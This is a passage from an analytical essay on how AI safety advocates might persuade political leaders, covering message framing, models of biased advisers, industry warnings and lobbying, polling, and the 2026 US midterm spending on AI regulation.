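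Political cues probably mattered more. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) found that American news coverage of climate change contained more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican voters' scepticism followed the Democratic messages more closely than the Republican ones. If AI works the same way, Republican voters could turn against a ban that only well-known Democrats support, even if Republican leaders never mention it.

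AI is an easier case than climate change in some important ways. Cutting emissions threatened coal and oil jobs in particular regions, many of which vote Republican. AI developers employ far fewer people, and many conservatives already resent them. Several heads of AI companies also say that their own product could cause a catastrophe, whereas oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science. But AI is harder in another respect, because experts still disagree about whether it could cause human extinction, while climate scientists came to agree that people were warming the planet. A sceptical politician can therefore easily find a respectable expert to quote.

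Voit and colleagues' failed replication concerned the environment, which was already a partisan subject, and conservative language did little to reduce that division. Advocates would do better to keep AI from becoming partisan than to rely on changing their language afterwards.

### Does tailoring the message backfire?

An argument that pleases one side can offend the other. Feinberg and Willer warn that claims about immigrants polluting the nation may make liberals more determined to support immigration. Miller's comparison between AI and immigrants, made in a talk that anyone can watch online, could put off people on the left in the same way. Heads of government also have to defend their reasons in public, so an advocate cannot rely on an argument staying private.

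Miller argues that most AI safety advocates lean left and have neglected potential allies on the right. AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers and effective altruists supports him, since fewer than 2% identified as conservative. If advocates don't adapt their message to an audience, it may reflect their own politics. They can reduce the risk of partisanship by emphasising different consequences to different audiences while describing the same danger and asking for the same policy.

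Moral arguments can also make it harder to reach a deal. In research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock*, Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues studied attitudes to technologies and found that moral and economic arguments were about equally persuasive, but moral arguments could make people less willing to compromise. Someone who thinks superintelligence is evil may reject a law that only requires companies to test it. Moral language may therefore suit an advocate who wants a total ban better than one who needs a majority for a modest bill.

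It is also unclear whether advocates can honestly appeal to the other side's values. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) asked 249 American liberals to choose a message about the environment for a conservative audience. Of these, 73% chose the conservative version, mainly because they expected it to work. Those who refused wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* reports that liberals are also less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights if it uses conservative moral language.

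A critic asked Miller whether he really shared his audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering. He replied that he is agnostic and accepts modest genetic selection, but dislikes the contempt that many AI safety advocates show for religion. His talk had mocked "liberal Bay Area atheists" without mentioning his own doubts, so some listeners probably thought he agreed with them more than he did. It is safer to find advocates who already hold the values they appeal to. AE Studio reached the same conclusion and called for genuine conservatives to make the case instead of people pretending to be conservative.

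Green-Lowe, the former congressional lobbyist, advises advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, to hire people from both, and to stop comparing AI with global warming or COVID. He thinks pushing for Biden's executive order was a mistake, because an executive order always comes from one party and this one would have reduced the risk only slightly. Defenders of the order reply that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and that the order drew attention to safety testing.

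Requiring support from both parties lets either one block a bill, which is a serious drawback if the danger is close. But a policy backed by only one party may not last. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. A Democratic Congress elected in November 2026 could not solve this problem by legislating alone, because Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

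## Whose advice does a leader believe?

Advocates who already share a leader's values have an advantage besides honesty. When someone who usually opposes regulation asks for it, a leader has to wonder what changed their mind, whereas the same request would be unsurprising from someone who wants to regulate most industries.

### Calvert's biased advisers

The political scientist Randall Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, asked how a rational leader should use imperfect advice. He concluded that a leader can sensibly prefer advisers who share his leanings, though this usually looks closed-minded, because the leader learns a lot when a like-minded adviser unexpectedly disagrees. Calvert did not assume that friendly advice is easier to get or more pleasant to hear.

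Suppose, for illustration, a prime minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger from AI is serious. She has two advisers who know more about it than she does, and she knows which way each leans.

| | Adviser who favours regulation | Adviser sceptical of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for regulation if the danger is serious | 95% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Calls for regulation if it is not | 70% of the time | 5% of the time |
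| Her estimate if the adviser calls for regulation | 25% | 75% |
| Her estimate if the adviser does not | 4% | 10% |

Suppose the danger is serious in 200 of 1,000 situations like this one. The adviser who favours regulation calls for it in 190 of those 200 and in 560 of the other 800, so about 25% of his calls (190 of 750) come when the danger is serious. The sceptic calls for regulation in 120 of the 200 and in 40 of the 800, so 75% of her calls (120 of 160) do.

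The general formula is:

new estimate = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is the leader's first estimate, *a* is the chance that the adviser calls for regulation if the danger is serious, and *b* is the chance that the adviser does so if it is not. A call for regulation is more persuasive the larger *a* is relative to *b*. For the sceptic, *a* is 12 times *b*, and for the other adviser it is only 1.4 times *b*.

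Which adviser is more useful depends on what the leader would otherwise do. Suppose a prime minister would regulate only if a serious danger were more likely than not. The adviser who favours regulation can't change her decision, because she would put the danger at 25% if that adviser recommended regulation and 4% if the advice were against it. The sceptic could change her decision by recommending regulation. A prime minister who would regulate even at a 5% chance is already prepared to act, and nothing the sceptic advises would stop her. She would change her mind only if the adviser who favours regulation advised against it. Each prime minister therefore learns more from the adviser who shares her leaning.

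*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's model to foreign policy. It argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert leaders to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser cannot, and that this matters most to leaders who will have to answer for a mistake. But a neutral adviser who called for regulation 80% of the time when the danger was serious and 10% of the time when it was not would still raise the prime minister's estimate of the chance of serious danger to 67%. A competent official body such as Britain's AI Security Institute can therefore be almost as persuasive as a converted sceptic.

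Advocates can't produce a sceptic's warning on demand. In the example, the sceptic calls for regulation only 16% of the time. If advocates press or pay her to call for it, and the leader finds out, her call is no longer a surprise.

A surprising warning may also fail if the leader starts with a very low estimate of the risk. A leader who starts at 1% would reach only 11% after hearing from the sceptic. Wiles and Bessent pushed for more government scrutiny although they were Trump's own appointees. They got him to sign a mild order but did not convince him that AI was dangerous, possibly because his initial estimate was so low. He was also hearing the opposite from other people he trusted.

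### Nixon and China

Leaders then have to convince the public, and a similar argument applies to their own credibility. Richard Nixon had spent years building a reputation as an anti-communist before he landed in China on 21 February 1972. Engelsberg Ideas' *Nixon’s dance with the chairman* describes the visit as a geopolitical breakthrough. Cukierman and Tommasi's *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998) explains why such a policy can be more credible when it comes from a leader who seemed unlikely to adopt it.

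In their model, the government knows more than voters about whether circumstances justify a policy. Voters see only the proposal, so they have to guess whether the government is responding to real circumstances or to its own ideology and internal politics. The further a proposal is from what the party normally wants, the more likely it is that the party is responding to circumstances.

A simplified example uses a scale of AI regulation from 0 (none) to 10 (a total ban). A typical voter wants 4. One party normally wants 2 and another normally wants 7, and voters attribute half of any departure from a party's usual position to new information about the danger. If the first party proposes 8, it has moved six points, so the voter moves three and now wants 7. If the second party proposes 8, it has moved only one point, so the voter moves half a point and now wants 4.5. The proposal is therefore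 1 point from what the voter wants if it comes from the first party, and 3.5 points away if it comes from the second. In the full model, the government also adjusts its proposal to improve its chances of re-election.

In a 1995 draft of the article, Cukierman and Tommasi give other examples, such as Menachem Begin, the hawkish Israeli prime minister who returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt. They expect such reversals when the necessary change is large and rare, its results will come long after the vote, and the government needs majority support. A strict law or treaty on AI would meet all these conditions. In their model, moderate changes are more likely to come from the party that normally wants them, so a rule on incident reporting probably doesn't need a sponsor who would normally oppose it.

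The theory has limits. As Cukierman and Tommasi acknowledge, Margaret Thatcher carried out large free-market reforms that everyone expected of her. People also remember the hawks who made peace better than the many who did not. And the theory explains why voters would believe a leader who changes course, but not why the leader would want to. Most Americans tell pollsters they favour stricter guardrails on AI, so a president who proposed them would have more trouble convincing his own party and donors than convincing voters.

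Still, advocates can use the argument to tell a leader who dislikes regulation that his record would make him more believable than his opponents if he ever judged a strict rule necessary. He would not have to disown that record to support the rule.

### Leaders who cannot check their advisers

In Calvert's model, the leader knows how each adviser leans and can interpret their recommendations accordingly, which real leaders often can't do. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) compares the American wars with Iraq in 1991 and 2003, when many of the same officials advised two Republican presidents, George H. W. Bush and his son George W. Bush. The father had been ambassador to the United Nations, director of the CIA and vice president, while the son had almost no experience of foreign policy.

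Saunders argues that an experienced leader knows what to ask, and that advisers prepare more carefully when they expect hard questions. George W. Bush asked few such questions. Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he asked General Tommy Franks about plans for after the war. Franks replied that there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns, and Bush seemed satisfied. Without closer supervision, Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gained power, and nobody properly tested their optimistic assumptions about the occupation.

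Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had the stature to challenge them but lost influence early on. Calvert's model may also explain why his doubts did not count for more. Powell was known as a sceptic, so Bush would have expected his doubts, while the same doubts from Rumsfeld would have surprised him. This is speculation, and two wars are a small sample. Saunders also notes that the September 2001 attacks and the worsening state of Iraq made the second decision different from the first.

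Nearly every head of government is inexperienced with AI, as the younger Bush was with foreign policy. Expertise rarely carries over from one subject to another, according to the research Saunders reviews, so a former finance minister may not know which questions to ask about loss of control. She also expects advisers to give inexperienced leaders proposals that sound more certain than they are. Hinton, who can offer only a rough personal estimate of the chance of extinction, would therefore be at a disadvantage against an adviser who confidently calls the danger imaginary. An advocate who exaggerated the danger would also have an advantage.

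There is broader evidence that advisers matter. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, using participants' biographies to estimate how hawkish each one was. Presidents made more aggressive choices when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the presidents' own hawkishness.

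But presidents decide who attends. Lyndon Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. Jost and colleagues tried to account for such choices, but they could not rule out from meeting records alone that presidents pick advisers who will recommend what they already want. If the result carries over to AI, advocates should care at least as much about who gets appointed to a body like Trump's Super Intelligence Force as about getting a meeting with the president.

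### Warnings from people who sell AI

Calvert's reasoning implies that company heads and their staff should be persuasive when they warn about AI, because they have an obvious interest in calling their product safe. Sunak treated their alarm as a reason to act in 2023, but by September 2026 Vance was calling their requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

Much of that suspicion concerned two documents. Employees of leading AI companies published the first, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list posted online (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later put the total at 1,324.

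The letter warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and The Decoder reported that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

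Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic took little risk by signing the letter, because their chief executives supported it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Amodei signed it himself. A leader should also not count the more than 1,300 signatures as that many independent warnings, because colleagues share information and influence one another.

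The second document was Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published that September. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he warned that a somewhat more capable swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, letting companies in democracies agree on limits without breaking competition law, and seeking agreements with China that could go as far as a full pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed the essay within two days.

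Trump then asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He called fear of AI a hoax, though his own question could have led him to take the warning more seriously. His former adviser Sacks answered that the companies wanted to form a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him as adding that if they insisted on their own regulatory framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to supervise it.

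This dispute over motives is about *b* in Calvert's formula, the chance that a company head would raise the alarm even if there were no serious danger. Suppose again that a leader sees a 20% chance of serious danger, and thinks a company head would warn 60% of the time if the danger were serious. If the leader thinks the company head would warn only 10% of the time otherwise, a warning raises the leader's estimate to 60%. If the leader thinks the company head would warn half the time anyway, to hold back competitors or attract investors, the estimate rises only to 23%. So two leaders can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same warning by Amodei.

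### Against interest, or against rivals?

Critics have good reasons to suspect self-interest. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than startups. Amodei suggested METR, a research group that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, METR gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Townhall adds that Amodei's essay never mentions product liability, which would cost Anthropic more the more harm its products did.

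Ojha defends Amodei in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* by noting that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and after Anthropic took the lead. This refutes the charge that he began warning of the danger only once he had a lead to protect. It doesn't rule out self-interest, because a company that is behind can also gain from slowing down the leader.

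The claim that such warnings are marketing for Anthropic's share sale, which some people made about Evan Hubinger's post, is also open to doubt. Anthropic's filing for the sale was expected to list a backlash against AI among the risks to investors, according to a CNBC report cited by Townhall. If the company expects public fear to hurt its business, it has less reason to spread that fear.

Amodei has since made proposals that would burden Anthropic more. On 30 November he set out five principles for legislation, under which the government could block a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises the principles but argues that he is acting out of self-interest. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The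 delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, although the claim comes from the company and six weeks is a modest sacrifice.

Much of the evidence fits both readings. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe but also feared losing to its rivals would ask for rules that bind everyone, and so would a company that only wanted to hold its rivals back. The two companies would respond differently to a rule that hurt them more than their competitors. Amodei could, for example, support strict liability or let the government choose evaluators with no ties to Anthropic.

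Suspicion of the companies also leads to different policies on the left and right. Sacks concludes that the government should leave AI mostly to existing law. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the solution but calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is necessary. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the monitoring Amodei compares to banking supervision would lack the serious government penalties that make banking supervision work. A leader on the left can therefore distrust Amodei completely and still want a stricter law than he proposed.

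Politicians who already wanted rules have welcomed the company warnings. On 4 September, the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development" in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They had also just seen the Hugging Face attack, so they may have taken little more than a phrase from the employees' letter.

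A warning from Jensen Huang would probably do more to persuade someone like Trump than another essay by Amodei. Huang profits from rapid AI development and has told Trump that he prefers light regulation, so almost nobody would expect him to ask for limits. He may, however, sincerely believe that limits are unnecessary.

### Who gets the meeting

A credible adviser is of little use if the leader never hears from them. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better access than non-donors. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, but told only a random selection of the offices that these people were donors.

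Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their office knew about the donations. Because the organisation chose at random which offices to tell, the mention of donations very likely caused the difference. The experiment did not test whether donors got the policies they wanted, or whether presidents behave like members of Congress. AI companies have money and access in Washington. Hindustan Times reported that Altman had repeatedly attended fundraisers with Trump and that White House officials regularly held calls with him and with Anthropic executives.

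In Britain, lgonza and a co-author counted ministers' meetings about AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The technology ministry held 314 of the industry meetings, roughly five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with that ministry, while everyone outside the industry combined had 28.

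The exact figures deserve some caution, partly because lgonza and the co-author have ties to ControlAI. They also put the ratio of industry to other voices at the technology ministry at 8.7 to 1, which, with 314 industry meetings, implies about 36 meetings with everyone else instead of 28. They may have counted the two groups differently, but industry is far ahead on either figure.

The comparison with ControlAI is also lopsided, as they acknowledge, because ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers while companies concentrate on ministers. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove that the companies had undue influence. The count also doesn't show what anyone said, so a meeting about a new data centre counts the same as one in which a company head warns about loss of control.

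It also leaves out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers, the political aides whom ministers appoint. These omissions could hide even more lobbying by industry, but also some of the most effective warnings. The letter that the AI Security Institute's staff sent to Burnham, for instance, would not appear in a list of ministers' meetings with outside organisations.

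## Does public opinion push leaders to act?

AI companies meet ministers far more often than campaigners do, but voters decide whether those ministers keep their jobs. Most Americans distrust AI and want rules for it, but for most of 2026 very few named it as their main concern. When AI became an election issue that November, candidates argued mostly about data centres and much less about catastrophe.

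### What voters tell pollsters

Two-thirds of American voters in the 2026 midterms thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. About six in ten held that view in the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 voters, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Neither figure measures fear of catastrophe, because someone who expects to lose a job to AI would give the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

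Support for safety rules is at least as broad. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, in which respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by about ten to one. That comparison favours mandatory standards, since many people who dislike having no rules might be content with a voluntary accord like Trump's.

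Poll answers also depend on the trade-off in the question. Most respondents to Gallup's poll were willing to accept slower AI development. People may be less willing when a question raises the prospect of China leading in AI, as the poll by America's New Majority Project did.

Republicans and Democrats differ only modestly on AI. Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), a consultancy's summary of several polls, reports a gap of 12 percentage points on requiring a safety review before companies release new models, and 14 points on worry about losing one's own job. Before ChatGPT's release, the gap between the parties' state legislators on formal regulation was much larger. Voters also haven't settled on a party to trust on AI. In a July 2026 Pew poll, 51% agreed with neither party's approach, according to Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has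 Landed*.

People feel most strongly about data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they would oppose one in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), and by November the figure in NBC's exit poll was 76%. Penta Group also cites a poll in which 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans backed a national moratorium on data centres, which suggests that the opposition is not only local. UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors* reports a Pew survey in which 59% viewed politicians' support for local data centres negatively.

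British voters want regulation too. In polling for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. But Burnham's announcement in November 2026 included no law on how companies develop AI, so a large majority in a poll is not enough by itself to produce one.

### Has fear of losing control faded?

Critics of extinction messaging often cite a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. They say the share of people concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about extinction were becoming more common. If both numbers came from the same question, put to similar samples, the fall would be a serious sign that the message loses its effect over time. But a 31-point fall is unusually large, and changes in the wording, answer options or countries surveyed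 could account for much of it. It would be unwise to plan a campaign around the figure without checking those details.

It may also be out of date. In September 2026 a post by Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned over extinction risk, introduced millions of people to the debate. Axios pointed out that Americans had already soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. Exit polls two months later found widespread concern about AI, but the question was about harm to society in general, so the results can't show whether fear of losing control has recovered.

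For advocates who want public pressure, people's willingness to act matters more than their worry. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, had 3,467 adults read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they then were to act. On its index, environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. Extinction may still be a good opening for a 45-minute briefing with a lawmaker, who, unlike a voter glancing at a petition, has time to ask how it could happen.

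### Why a popular rule may move few votes

Suppose two candidates are otherwise tied, and only one backs an AI rule that 75% of voters support and 25% oppose. Suppose also that 2% of voters, or 20 in every 1,000, choose by this issue. If their views on the rule match those of the whole electorate, 15 vote for the candidate who backs it and 5 for the opponent. The other 980 split evenly, so the candidate who backs the rule wins 505 to 495, a lead of one percentage point despite three-to-one support for the rule.

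In general, when the voters who care are typical of the rest:

lead = salience × (support − opposition)

With salience at 2%, the lead is 0.02 × (75 − 25), or 1 point. At 24%, it would be 12 points, enough to decide most contested elections. A candidate who backs a popular rule can still lose if its opponents care more about the issue. If 15 of the 20 voters in the example worked for AI companies and opposed the rule, that candidate would lose by 495 to 505.

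Pollsters have measured how important AI is to voters in several ways. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in contested districts which issue Congress should put first. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. AI was not among the published results, which include only answers given by at least 4% of voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to guess voters' top three issues. The exit polls asked people how much AI or data centres had influenced their vote. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports NBC's figure.

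| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | AI as the most important issue | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, July | AI as the one issue to discuss | Under 4% |
| Punchbowl News, spring | Staff who put AI or data centres in voters' top three | 6% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Data centres "crucial" to vote | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | AI a "crucial" factor | About 25% |

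AI probably did become more important to voters between July and November, after the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's post and months of campaign advertising. But much of the difference must come from the questions. A voter can call any number of issues crucial but can name only one as the most important. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. About four in ten chose the economy as the single most important issue facing the country and three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for AI, immigration, health care and everything else combined.

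The share of voters who actually choose a candidate based on AI issues is therefore probably closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. It may still be enough to matter in a close race.

### How opinion reaches politicians

Politicians respond to what they think voters want, and they are often wrong about it. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), asked 3,765 American state legislators and candidates for state office what people in their districts thought about nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it most. One likely reason is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact their legislators, which gave politicians a skewed picture of opinion in their districts.

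AI was not one of the nine issues, but if the same is true of it, a minister who mostly meets AI companies will underestimate how many voters want rules. However, congressional staff seem to have judged about right how important AI was to voters in the spring of 2026, since the polls of voters gave similarly low figures.

Correcting legislators' misjudgements of public opinion can change how they vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special session of the legislature. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. They report in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) that these legislators were much more likely to vote with their constituents than those who received no results.

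Advocates could copy this by polling individual districts on an AI bill shortly before a vote. Such polls would have less effect on a president or prime minister, who has private pollsters and already knows that AI is unpopular. The New Mexico legislators also faced one specific decision and had little information about local opinion on it, and no national leader had called the problem a hoax.

Some evidence on AI itself comes from Schiff (2024), *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, which compared 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. In a week when the public's tweets about AI were one standard deviation above normal, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets on it, a rise of 22% over their weekly average. Congress's tweets had hardly any influence on the public's.

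Congress's response varied by topic. When the public discussed AI's role in innovation and the economy, congressional tweets on that theme rose by 20%. The rise was 13% for ethics, which included safety, and could have been chance. For competition with China, it was 4%. Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress only on the economic theme. But the gap between 20% and 13% is small, and there were too few congressional tweets to rule out a real effect on ethics too. Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of members' AI tweets to about half, without the public leading the shift.

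People who tweet about AI are also not typical voters, and politicians can tweet about an issue without acting on it. Some other event could have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week. Still, the study suggests that warnings about jobs and electricity bills reach Congress more easily than warnings about rogue AI, which matches what happened in 2026.

An organised minority can have influence. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of New York University research on more than 122 million tweets, reports that state legislators respond most to partisans in their state who follow politics closely. On an issue that few people rank first, a few thousand persistent supporters of a legislator's own party may influence that legislator more than a large majority in a national poll.

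### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI rules in 2026. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, backed by Anthropic and Amodei, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million.

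| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lighter regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are not comparable because, according to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had no real record on AI. A group that gives money to likely winners may be buying access to future legislators more than it is changing who gets elected.

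Their most direct contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan that June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Bores as buried by Big Tech's money, but on these figures the network supporting him spent almost twice as much. The race shows that money alone could not elect an AI safety champion, but not that voters rejected his views on AI, since local candidates differ in many other ways.

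Both networks mostly stayed out of the general election. Leading the Future thought primaries were a better place to build candidates' name recognition and shape their positions on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) says the networks changed tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

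The main exception was South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Committees that supported the industry spent $4 million to $5 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning. Crypto accounts for most of that total, however, so the losses only partly reflect voters' views on AI.

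### Did AI change any races?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win both chambers of Congress. Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans on platforms that included a hard line on data centres, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026).

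But voters had stronger reasons than AI to vote against Republicans. Prices had risen 3.7% in a year, the war with Iran had made fuel more expensive, and about two-thirds of voters told the AP that Trump's policies had contributed to inflation. Republicans would have lost many of these seats even if nobody had mentioned AI.

Some of the evidence that AI affected election results is weaker than it looks. Newsweek scored members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters" who favoured rapid adoption. To show that this position lost them their seats, Newsweek would have to compare them with Republicans who won in similar districts. If most of those winners were boosters too, the figure would not be evidence of an effect. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that a survey for the advocacy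 group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, but voters can prefer a party on one issue without voting for it because of that issue.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters did not want a data centre in their area, yet they predominantly voted for Republican candidates. Party loyalty outweighed the issue for them, so any votes that AI changed probably came from independents and a small share of Republicans.

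The case for an effect is strongest in Ohio. Senator Jon Husted had voted for tax breaks for data centres, and his opponent Sherrod Brown made them a central issue. Earlier that year, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee had no reason to exaggerate its own candidate's weakness to promote regulation. Even so, nobody can say whether Husted would have won without the issue.

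Local ballot measures provide clearer evidence because people vote on data centres separately from other political issues. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters overwhelmingly backed resolutions to halt data centre construction. These results show how people vote when AI policy is the only issue, which it almost never is when they elect a national leader.

The elections brought advocates worried about catastrophe a more direct gain in the House, where Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, won seats with Public First's help. A moratorium on data centres would help these advocates less. It could slow companies by limiting their computing power, but they could build elsewhere, and it would not require them to test or control their existing models.

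### Trump against the polls

Trump's example seems to disprove the idea that public opinion alone moves leaders. Voters wanted stricter rules on AI, but he refused them and called the danger a hoax less than two months before an election.

His one concession on safety was the voluntary accord, which he signed five weeks before the election. Electoral pressure may have influenced the timing, but it can't fully explain the accord, because after the election his officials set deadlines for it. The election result did not soften his opposition to binding rules.

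Trump is also a poor test of electoral pressure, since he cannot run for president again. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, did have to face voters. In 2025 he said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew in 2026, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Trump kept supporting them. Both men belong to the same party and faced the same backlash, so this suggests that leaders respond more to public opinion when their own jobs are at risk.

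This comparison covers only two politicians, and the Texas case also shows that a leader may concede very little. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits after Abbott's announcement. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only". Abbott lost despite announcing the pause. Advocates who win a promise under electoral pressure need a way to check whether the government keeps it.

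### The 2028 primaries

If the current president won't act, advocates could try to influence who comes next. Herd proposes electing a president from either party who sincerely worries about AI. He expects every serious candidate to sound cautious by the general election because AI is so unpopular, so voters would be unable to tell who means it. They would therefore need to choose a sincere candidate in the primaries, when both parties select new candidates, and advocates would have until the end of 2027 to find such candidates or convince people who might run. He argues that a president could then use existing powers to slow development without waiting for Congress.

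A commenter on Herd's post objected that AI is too low a priority to decide many primary votes, and cited the Pew poll in which it did not appear. Herd conceded that AI might not become a prominent issue in time. But he pointed out that voters' other concerns are fragmented, and that immigration is the top issue for only 7%. AI would therefore not need to rise far to affect what candidates promise and whom they hire. He also thinks candidates who keep repeating a concern tend to come to believe it. This last claim is speculative, and Trump's accord did not visibly have that effect on him.

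Bores lost his primary even though advocates had a committed candidate and plenty of money, which is a warning for the plan. But presidential candidates get far more attention, and advocates don't need an AI specialist to win. Another commenter noted that prediction markets implied a more than 80% chance that the next president would come from a small group of well-known politicians. Briefing all of them early would cost less than promoting an outsider, and would reach those who had not yet taken a firm position.

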